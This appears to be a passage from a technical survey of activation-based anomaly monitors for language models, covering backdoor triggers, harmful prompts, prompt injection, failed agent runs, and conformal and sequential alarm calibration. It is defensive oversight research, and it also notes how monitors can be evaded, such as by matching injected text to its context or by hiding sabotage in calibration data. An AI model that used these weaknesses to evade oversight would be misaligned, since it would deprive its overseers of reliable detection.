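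The clearest results come from models trained to misbehave. Jenner and colleagues warn that this is an imperfect test for scheming, where the main worry is a model that first misbehaves without such training. The reference model must also start without the mechanism that causes the bad behaviour. Otherwise, it may reproduce the suspect model's activations even on trigger prompts, and the difference between the two will disappear.

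## How the definitions perform on language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used its Alice and Bob models to compare more than a dozen definitions of normal on the same tasks. None worked on every task, and most tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. In later tests on harmful prompts, backdoors and failed agent runs, reported AUROCs are often above 0.9. A detector can score this high by responding to a prompt's topic, length or wording rather than to anything unusual in how the model processes it.

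### The Alice and Bob tests

A simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the original version, which had only two names. For the harder version, with sixteen names on each side, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of questions. Five sets covered arithmetic, and the others covered city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted data combined the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, and the test data combined the hardest quarter with twelve new names from each group.

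The table gives AUROCs averaged over tasks. Offline detectors, unlike online ones, receive the whole batch of unlabelled test questions before scoring any of them.

| Setting | Input to the detector | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Offline | Activations | Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.778 | – |
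| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
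| Online | Sparse features | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Sparse features | Mahalanobis, no correlations | – | 0.729 |
| Online | Output of a flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Output of a flow | Density under the flow's prior | – | 0.581 |
| Online | Answers to reworded questions | Size of the change | 0.506 | – |

"Effects on a probe" are attributions that use a probe trained to predict the model's answer in place of the answer itself. An earlier EleutherAI post on the Mistral experiments gives 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on activations, so small differences between rows mean little.

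Quantum entropy, the best score on both models, first rescales activations so that the trusted data have variance 1 in every direction. Let $z$ be a rescaled test activation, measured from the trusted mean, and let $C$ be the covariance of all the rescaled test activations. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$s(z) = z^\top e^{\alpha C} z$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Increasing $\alpha$ gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do, until only the most variable direction counts.

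Quantum entropy works well when anomalies are common. Suppose Bob's questions shift activations by five standard deviations along one direction and make up half of the test data. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to 7.25, so the direction stands out. If one case in a thousand were anomalous, the variance would rise to only 1.025. Quantum entropy is therefore better suited to auditing a suspicious batch than to catching a rare anomaly the first time it occurs.

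### Arithmetic and other tasks

Averages over tasks hide a large gap between arithmetic and everything else. This table gives AUROCs averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
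| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentence inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On Llama, the arithmetic tasks average 0.92 and the others 0.50, which is no better than guessing. On Mistral, the averages are 0.90 and 0.69.

There was little to detect on hemispheres, science and sentence inference, because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on those tasks. It did learn to do so on city populations and sentiment, but most detectors still did little better than guessing. The city data had an extra difficulty, because the right answer was "true" for every easy Alice question and "false" for every hard one, but the Mistral detectors averaged 0.91 despite the same shift. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work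 a lower priority.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, so the results raise the possibility that anomalies become harder to detect as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Why most definitions gave the same result

Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. So when one definition failed on a task, switching to another rarely helped. Two detectors with similar AUROCs could still flag different questions, because AUROC measures performance over a whole set of questions.

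The distance between the two groups of activations predicted success much better than the choice of definition did. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for Alice and Bob test questions at one layer, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the test activations. EleutherAI measured separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception, possibly because their answers shifted sharply between the easy and hard sets.

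A simple Gaussian model gives similar thresholds. Suppose activations have variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and Bob's questions shift them by $\delta$ standard deviations in total. Then $S$ is about $\delta^2/4{,}096$. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.63 at $S = 0.01$ (a shift of 6.4 standard deviations) and above 0.99 at $S = 0.1$ (a shift of about 20).

A designer cannot compute $S$ in advance, because doing so requires examples of the anomaly. She also cannot infer it from how strange the behaviour is, because separation in the activations was only weakly related to separation in the model's outputs ($R^2 = 0.09$). A large change in answers may therefore come with a small shift in activations.

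EleutherAI had already trained flows on activations from the original Llama, before any fine-tuning, to turn those activations into independent draws from a Laplace distribution, the flow's prior. The density of the transformed activations under that prior was a poor anomaly score, with a mean AUROC of 0.581. The Mahalanobis distance of the same transformed activations from the transformed trusted data had a mean AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. On addition, density scored 0.475 and Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations scored 0.994.

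EleutherAI's explanation is that fine-tuning or the question format had moved all the activations away from the prior. Suppose the prior is centred at 0 in one coordinate of the flow's output, while Alice's questions average 10 and Bob's average 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. Bob's questions then score as more normal than Alice's under the prior, which gives an AUROC of 0.02, while distance from the trusted mean gives 0.97. The flow could represent complicated shapes, but it had learned them from the wrong reference distribution. Refitting only a mean and covariance to the trusted data recovered the lost performance. A flow trained on the trusted data itself might do better than either. The prior score, as EleutherAI describes it, also leaves out the flow's volume term, so it is not the full density of the activation.

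### Behaviour or name?

The detectors worked about equally well whether or not Bob's rule gave Alice's answer. On Mistral, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.828 when the two agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. A detector of unusual mechanisms should have this property, because the model may be following Bob's rule in both cases, but a detector that only recognised which group a name belonged to would have it too.

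The modular addition result on Mistral supports the second interpretation. Johnston and colleagues list this task among those on which the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet the detectors averaged 0.88. The detectors had detected a difference between Alice and Bob prompts that had little effect on the model's answers.

Still, a text monitor would probably not have matched them. Given only trusted prompts with four Alice-like names, it would have no basis for sorting twenty-four unfamiliar names into two groups, unless the lists differed in some obvious way. The fine-tuned model had learned which names went together, and its activations reflected that. This is an advantage of activations over text, though they revealed the name's group and not the faulty rule.

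Attribution features come closer to measuring the rule, since they record which attention heads affected the answer. Their performance was less closely correlated with that of activations, at 0.60. On Mistral's sentence-inference task, the local outlier factor combined across layers scored 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. On Llama's sentiment task, it scored 0.741 with effects on a probe and 0.488 with activations. But on Mistral's sentiment task attributions scored 0.432 and activations 0.658, and on average attributions did no better than activations. Simple combinations of the two did not help either. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, the best combination with attributions scored 0.850, against 0.871 for activations alone. A designer would need to know beforehand which features suit the task.

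### Harmful prompts and their wording

Detectors of harmful prompts report much higher figures. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, presents LatentBiopsy, which reduces each activation to one number. It takes the activations $h$ at the last token of 200 safe prompts, finds the direction $c$ in which they vary most, and measures the angle

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot c}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

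The score is the negative log density of $\theta$ under a Gaussian fitted to the safe prompts. It flags angles that are too large or too small, so the accepted region is in effect a one-dimensional typical set.

Llorente-Saguer tested six versions of two small Qwen models. The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. AUROCs ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. They barely changed when the models had been altered to stop them from refusing requests, so the signal does not depend on the refusal mechanism.

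The score had to be two-sided because the average angle was higher for harmful prompts in one model and lower in another. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, it was 1.18 radians for safe prompts and 1.80 for harmful ones. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 1.76 for safe prompts and 1.32 for harmful ones. A detector that flagged only large angles would have rated the second model's harmful prompts as more normal than its safe ones.

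But the harmful prompts had suspiciously similar angles. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, their standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template, which makes their activations at the last token nearly identical. LatentBiopsy also separated AdvBench perfectly from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. AdvBench is mostly commands and XSTest is mostly questions, so sentence type could explain that result too.

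The narrow cluster of harmful prompts also makes the AUROC misleading. The cluster is about 2.3 standard deviations from the safe mean, using the standard deviation of the safe angles. If safe angles were exactly Gaussian, a threshold that flagged 1% of safe prompts would be at 2.58 standard deviations and miss nearly every harmful prompt. The reported precision implies that, in the actual data, catching 90% of harmful prompts meant flagging about 10% of safe ones.

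*False Sense of Security* (2025) tests how much detectors rely on such patterns. Its probes are supervised, but several of its dataset pairs are similar to those above, including AdvBench against Alpaca. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on that pair fell from 99.5% on the original prompts to 20.6% on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. Across the reported combinations of models and data, accuracy fell from at least 98.6% to between 8% and 37%. The probes had mostly learned the format of instructions and certain trigger words. An anomaly detector fitted to Alpaca needs no labels, but it could respond to the same features because they differ between the two datasets.

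*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing 70 harmful requests with 70 legitimate requests about the same material. Probes trained on broad collections could score a harmful request above its legitimate partner, but the scores of the two groups overlapped across pairs. Suppose harm adds 1 to a score, while the topic adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 that is the same for both members of a pair. The harmful request then always scores higher than its partner, but the AUROC over all requests is only 0.59. A monitor that applies one threshold to every request needs a high AUROC over all requests, so ranking each pair correctly is not enough.

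Simple definitions remain competitive on larger models and broader data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe text only and tested them on three categories of unsafe behaviour. Their simplest method groups safe prompts by their sparse features, finds the group centre closest to a new prompt, and adds up the prompt's differences from that centre over the features that fire most often on safe text. A second method trains a small correction to the autoencoder for each group and scores new prompts by their reconstruction error.

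| Model | Distance in common features | Corrected autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

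The better of the two sparse methods beat Mahalanobis distance by 0.076 on GPT-oss but by less than 0.04 on every other model. The first method uses only 1–2% of the features and leaves out the rare ones, which count most in a score based on surprise. It therefore flags prompts in which common features have unusual strengths, and it cannot respond to features outside the selected set. Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe prompts fell into a small subset of the safe groups, as one would expect if the signal came partly from topic.

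### Controls for length and context

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) defines normal activations by how they change between layers. At the last token of a prompt, the monitor takes the difference $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, standardises each coordinate using 200 clean prompts, and computes the length of the result, which is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. It then combines these lengths over all layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, using shrinkage to stabilise the covariance estimate. The monitor decides whether to flag a prompt before the model generates any text.

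The monitor let through only 0.9% of prompts containing a backdoor trigger on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma 2, averaged over 14 backdoors for each model. Its false positive rate was about 15%, above the 10% Min and colleagues had aimed for. The monitor failed on two other backdoored models, letting through about 77% of triggered prompts. These models also showed the hidden behaviour on ordinary prompts, so the clean examples already contained the behaviour the monitor was supposed to flag.

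Min and colleagues tested the monitor on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model has to process. They compared each document with and without the injected text. The monitor caught every injection written in plain language, across four models and two settings. Injection makes a document longer, but length did not explain the result, because documents that grew more tended to have smaller increases in score.

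The monitor caught all injected code in emails, where code is out of place. When the task was answering questions about code, it caught 43% on Llama 3 8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma 2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. On the first three models, the monitor was evidently relying in part on the code being out of place in the document. An attacker could remove that part of the signal by matching the injected text to its context.

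Another control used harmful requests without jailbreak wording. The monitor flagged 27% of them on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. It may have flagged them because their content was harmful, or only because they differed from the 200 clean prompts in some other way. Telling these explanations apart would require testing harmless requests written in the same style.

Typicality also works on text alone. *Trust The Typical* (2026) converts safe text into vectors with three separate embedding models, then fits a density to measures of how each text relates to its neighbours. The method needs no access to the monitored model, so an activation monitor has to be compared with a text monitor fitted to the same trusted data. Few studies of anomaly detection make this comparison.

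### Failed agent runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) make that comparison in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. When a run fails, the agent often stops early, reports no error and ends the conversation politely.

The monitor learns the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate from successful runs only. Just before each action, it reads the final-layer activation $h_t$ and computes

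$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

The score for the run is the highest $z_t$. The main test used 660 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, of which 64 were successful.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
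| Distance in text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations beat every baseline overall, but on the airline tasks, counting steps did almost as well. Most of the advantage comes from the shop tasks, which had only 18 successful runs. A maximum over steps also tends to rise with the number of steps, even if no step is unusual. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score predictable from transcript length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.679, compared with 0.543 for the text embedding.

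The text embedding's score depended heavily on which model played the customer in the conversation. In one set of runs GPT-4o played the customer, and the text embedding scored 0.805 while activations scored 0.781. When a smaller open model played the customer, the text embedding's score fell to 0.547 and the activations' score rose to 0.810. A low text score in one experiment is therefore poor evidence that text contains little information.

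The two signals also catch different failures. In one run, the agent tried to exchange an order using an invented order number. The text looked like a normal request, but the activation was far from the trusted mean. In another run, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human. The activation looked ordinary, but the wording revealed the failure.

The hardest cases are failures without any tool error. On 73 of these, activations scored 0.624 and text scored 0.582, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Activations did better than chance, but there is little evidence that they did better than text on these failures, where a monitor is most needed.

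Naagarajan and Streif repeated the test on seven combinations of model and task in which agents answered arithmetic or financial questions. Activations did better than the text embedding in six. They did better than transcript length in only four, tied with it in one and did worse in two. With Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, length scored 0.76 and activations scored 0.65.

Sparse features did not isolate the problem. The best single feature scored 0.63 on the customer-service runs, compared with 0.80 for distance in the full activation. The failure seems to be spread across many directions, which makes it better suited to a distance measure than most anomalies discussed so far.

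### Simple baselines from the original computation

Oldfield and colleagues used trained monitors, so their study measures what information activations contain and does not test a definition of normal. They compared original activations with those from altered reruns, and also tried a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers.

In their main task, predicting whether a hint changed the model's answer, the hint is a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. If $q^*$ is the hinted answer and $q'$ the alternative, the baseline score is

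$$\log p(q') - \log p(q^*)$$

A model that favors the hinted answer by only a small margin would probably have answered differently without the hint. Across four models, using this margin to detect whether the hint had mattered gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. Monitors with access to the original computation scored 0.96 to 0.98, and asking the model whether the hint had mattered gave only 0.64 to 0.80.

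The baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on the harder questions than on the rest. These were the cases where paraphrasing changed what the model would have answered without the hint. The monitors with original access also did worse on them, but their performance dropped less than the baseline's.

In a second task, the model reviewed code that came with an injected instruction to approve it. The baseline, a subtraction of two output numbers, scored 0.56 on Qwen3-14B, while the activation monitor scored 0.94. On Gemma 4 12B, the baseline scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference within the margin of error. The monitor's advantage over the baseline therefore depended on the model, even on the same task.

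## From an anomaly score to an alarm with a known error rate

An anomaly score needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and thresholds taken from a fitted formula can be badly wrong. Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking each new score among the scores of held-out normal cases. This limits the false alarm rate for any score, provided that new normal cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Whether the alarms are useful also depends on how rare anomalies are, how often the monitor tests each conversation and how fast the traffic changes.

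### Conformal p-values

The designer splits the trusted data in two. She fits the detector to one part and uses it to score the $n$ cases in the other, the calibration set. If high scores indicate anomalies, the conformal p-value of a new case $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $p(x) \leq \alpha$.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply to anomaly detection, takes a few lines. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1, which gives

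$$P\big(p(X)\leq\alpha\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

Ties can only raise the p-value. With 999 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which occurs when the new case outscores all of them.

The proof makes no assumption about what the score measures or what shape the normal region has. It holds for a score based on a Gaussian shell, a count of new sparse features, or a random number. A random score has the guaranteed false positive rate $\alpha$, but it also catches only a share $\alpha$ of anomalies. Chen and colleagues note that controlling false positives does not limit the share of unsafe cases missed. Calibrated scores are also still subject to the theorem that no single-sample test beats guessing against every alternative.

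Conformal calibration can keep the error rate within its target in practice. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared ways of setting thresholds for three language models that classify emails. The other methods' thresholds missed a 1% target error rate by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one for Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it by 3 points. The conformal thresholds stayed within the target on new emails from the same collection.

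### The luck of one calibration set

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, but she has only one. Bates and colleagues show that, for independent cases with continuous scores, the actual false positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With a 0.1% target, about 14% of calibration sets give a rate more than twice the target.

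*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the false positive rate to stay within its limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $m$ independent calibration scores. The false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores fall below the level that a share $\alpha$ of normal cases exceed, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below 5%, the designer needs 59 calibration cases for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 64 successful runs in Naagarajan and Streif's main agent study would barely support a 5% limit, even if none had been used to fit the detector.

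*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set usually make the monitor raise too few alarms. Suppose five of the 999 calibration cases are acts of sabotage that outscore every normal case, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.001 or lower. It catches a new act of the same kind only if that act outscores all five, which happens one time in six. With a clean calibration set, it would catch the act every time. If the hidden anomalies score lower than normal cases, contamination can instead raise the false positive rate above its target.

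### When anomalies are very rare

Even a valid threshold can produce alarms that are almost always false. Suppose one case in a million is truly anomalous, and the monitor catches 90% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

$$\frac{0.9\times10^{-6}}{0.9\times10^{-6} + 0.001\times(1-10^{-6})} \approx 0.0009$$

If one conversation in a million is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, and only about one alarm in 1,100 will be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million, with the detector still catching 90% of anomalies. Conformal p-values that small require at least 1.1 million calibration cases.

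A second check can reduce the false alarms to a manageable number. If a reviewing model independently dismisses 99.9% of them, about one remains per million conversations. More could remain if the two models' errors are correlated, for example if both the monitor and the reviewer misclassify harmless but strange requests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values of $m$ cases, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags those $k$ cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the expected share below $q$ even though the conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. But it needs a batch of cases, and it cannot make up for a small calibration set. With a million conversations, 999 calibration cases and $q = 10\%$, the procedure flags nothing unless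 at least 10,000 conversations have the smallest possible p-value. Normal traffic supplies about 1,000 of these, so roughly 9,000 would have to be anomalies.

### Many tokens and many layers

A 1% false positive rate per token gives an average of 20 flags in a 2,000-token response. Dependence between tokens doesn't change this average, but it does change how the flags are spread across responses. If the scores of all tokens in a response rise and fall together, 1% of responses might have 2,000 flags each and the rest none. If the tokens are independent, nearly every response has at least one flag. According to Gao, with $n$ tests that each have false positive rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). For ten tests at 5% each, that chance is 40% if the tests are independent and between 5% and 50% otherwise.

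The designer can avoid estimating this dependence by calibrating on whole responses. She reduces each response to one number, such as its highest token score, and ranks that number among those from normal responses. Each response then counts as one calibration case, however many tokens it contains. If an agent makes several attempts at a task and a reviewer handles them together, she can calibrate on whole tasks in the same way.

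In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated on sequences in this way, using safety scores from trained models. Their monitor compares the score at each step with a single threshold and stops the output at the first alarm. On mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, it was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests and raised its alarms earlier. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. On solutions by Mistral 7B, at a false alarm rate near 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions using scores from a separate checking model, but only about half using Mistral's own token probabilities.

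Whole-response calibration controls the average false-alarm rate, but not the rate for every kind of response. Because a response's maximum score tends to rise with its length, long responses may account for most of the false alarms. Calibrating short and long responses separately would fix this but would need more data.

Testing several layers also raises the false alarm rate. If each of 32 layers has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27.5% when the layers are independent and could be as high as 32% when they are not. Dividing a 1% error rate equally among the layers keeps the overall rate at or below 1%, however the layers depend on one another. Each layer then needs a p-value of at most 0.0003125 to raise an alarm, which requires at least 3,199 calibration cases. This correction can be stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers often respond to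 the same things. A designer can instead combine the layers into one score and calibrate only that score. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) keeps several scores separate, computing a conformal p-value for each and comparing the ranked p-values with a series of thresholds.

Some standard ways of combining p-values fail here. Fisher's method adds up $-2\log p$ and assumes the p-values are independent, but an unlucky calibration set pushes the p-values of all new cases in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that when a batch has three times as many cases as the calibration set, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% error rate has a 20.5% error rate in the limit of large samples. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate exceeds 70%.

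### Tests that run indefinitely

An operator may also want to know whether traffic from an account, or from the whole service, has changed. Repeating an ordinary test every day doesn't work. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate is almost certain to raise one within a year.

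Sequential tests control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains such a test as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth. Each new case multiplies it by an e-value, a non-negative number whose average under that hypothesis is at most 1, whatever happened before. When the average is exactly 1, the wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value.

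The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the bettor stops at that point, expected wealth cannot exceed the initial 1. But if the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ were greater than $\alpha$, expected wealth would exceed $\alpha\times 1/\alpha = 1$. The chance of an alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$, however long the test runs. This is Ville's inequality.

For activations, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, bet on whether a calibrated monitor will flag the next request. Let $\varepsilon$ be the false positive rate and $r$ the higher flag rate that the bettor expects after a change:

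$$e_t = \begin{cases} r/\varepsilon & \text{if request } t \text{ is flagged}\\ (1-r)/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, a flag multiplies wealth by 10 and an unflagged request multiplies it by 0.909. Under normal traffic the average factor is 1. If the flag rate rises to 10% at the start, wealth typically reaches 1,000 after about 48 requests. If it rises only to 2%, wealth tends to shrink and this bet will probably miss the change. A single anomalous request has little effect, so the method suits persistent changes.

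The test also has to cope with a change that starts late. After 1,000 normal requests, this bettor's wealth is typically around $e^{-71}$, and recovering from that adds nearly 500 requests to the delay. Farran's solution divides the initial wealth among bets that start at every possible time $\tau$, with shares $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. The total wealth is easy to update:

$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right)$$

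In the example, this cuts the delay after 1,000 normal requests from about 540 requests to about 140. For a service that runs for years, *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) also describes procedures that limit how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested several scores on hidden states from the layer that best separated normal requests from example anomalies. The table gives their results for Mahalanobis distance. The last column is the share of request streams that set off the sequential alarm.

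| Normal requests | Tested requests | AUROC | Share flagged | Sequential alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence inference | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Travel | Banking | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Some banking topics | Other banking topics | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Some banking topics | Same topics, paraphrased | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
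| Film reviews | New film reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The sentence-inference requests scored higher than most newsgroup posts but never crossed the threshold, so accumulating their scores could not raise an alarm. The weak signal from other banking topics did accumulate into alarms. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which kept the original meaning, yet the monitor flagged all of them.

### What sequential tests assume

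An e-value must average at most 1 given everything that came before it. If each new case joins the reference set, exchangeability makes the successive p-values independent, and bets on them satisfy this condition. But after a change, the new cases accumulate in the reference set, so later cases like them gradually look normal. A test that starts after the change has no earlier cases to compare them with. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this failure and finds that tests of exchangeability do not in general distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

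A frozen calibration set does not absorb the change, but its sampling error affects every later bet. If the true flag rate is 1.5% and the bettor assumes 1%, the average factor exceeds 1 and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Using an upper confidence limit for the flag rate would protect against this but slow detection. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured false alarms on 0–1% of normal streams for a martingale that reused 500 frozen reference scores, but did not prove a false-alarm guarantee over unlimited time.

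Tokens within a response are harder to handle because their order matters and neighbouring activations resemble each other. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) can multiply e-values token by token because the watermark is designed to make them independent, but activation scores lack this property. *E-valuator* (2025) allows for dependence between an agent's steps by modelling the sequence of scores in successful and unsuccessful runs. This requires examples of failure, which a monitor for unseen misbehaviour lacks.

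### New users, new tasks and model updates

Exchangeability fails whenever new traffic differs from the calibration data in a way that affects the score. This can happen without any misuse, for example when new customers change the mix of topics. Leong found that false alarms from a test on recent safety-classifier scores rose 5.4-fold under mixed production traffic, unless the test was recalibrated on representative traffic. A threshold that meets its false positive target on each of several known sources also meets it on any mixture of them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses this property, which does not extend to sources missing from calibration.

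Updating the model changes the activations even if the users stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and kept them fixed while updating the models. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a targeted test, this map repaired all 111 probes that needed it. An anomaly monitor would still need its threshold rechecked, because a uniform rise in scores increases false alarms without changing the AUROC.

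The guarantee also lapses if anyone optimises the model against the score.

Gao's audit of supervised activation monitors shows how these problems combine. These monitors face the same calibration problem as anomaly detectors. Gao set thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then tested the thresholds on new cases. The table covers the monitors that used only activations.

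| Target | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Obeying injected instructions, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Obeying injected instructions, average of tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
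| Failures of a web agent | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

In the test on injected instructions, an agent attempted each case ten times, and the monitor had to predict for each attempt whether the agent would obey the instructions. A case counted as caught if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed, and as a false alarm if it flagged at least one in which the agent did not, so the same case could count as both. Averaging activations over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts, but at the 5% limit the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, which is still poor.

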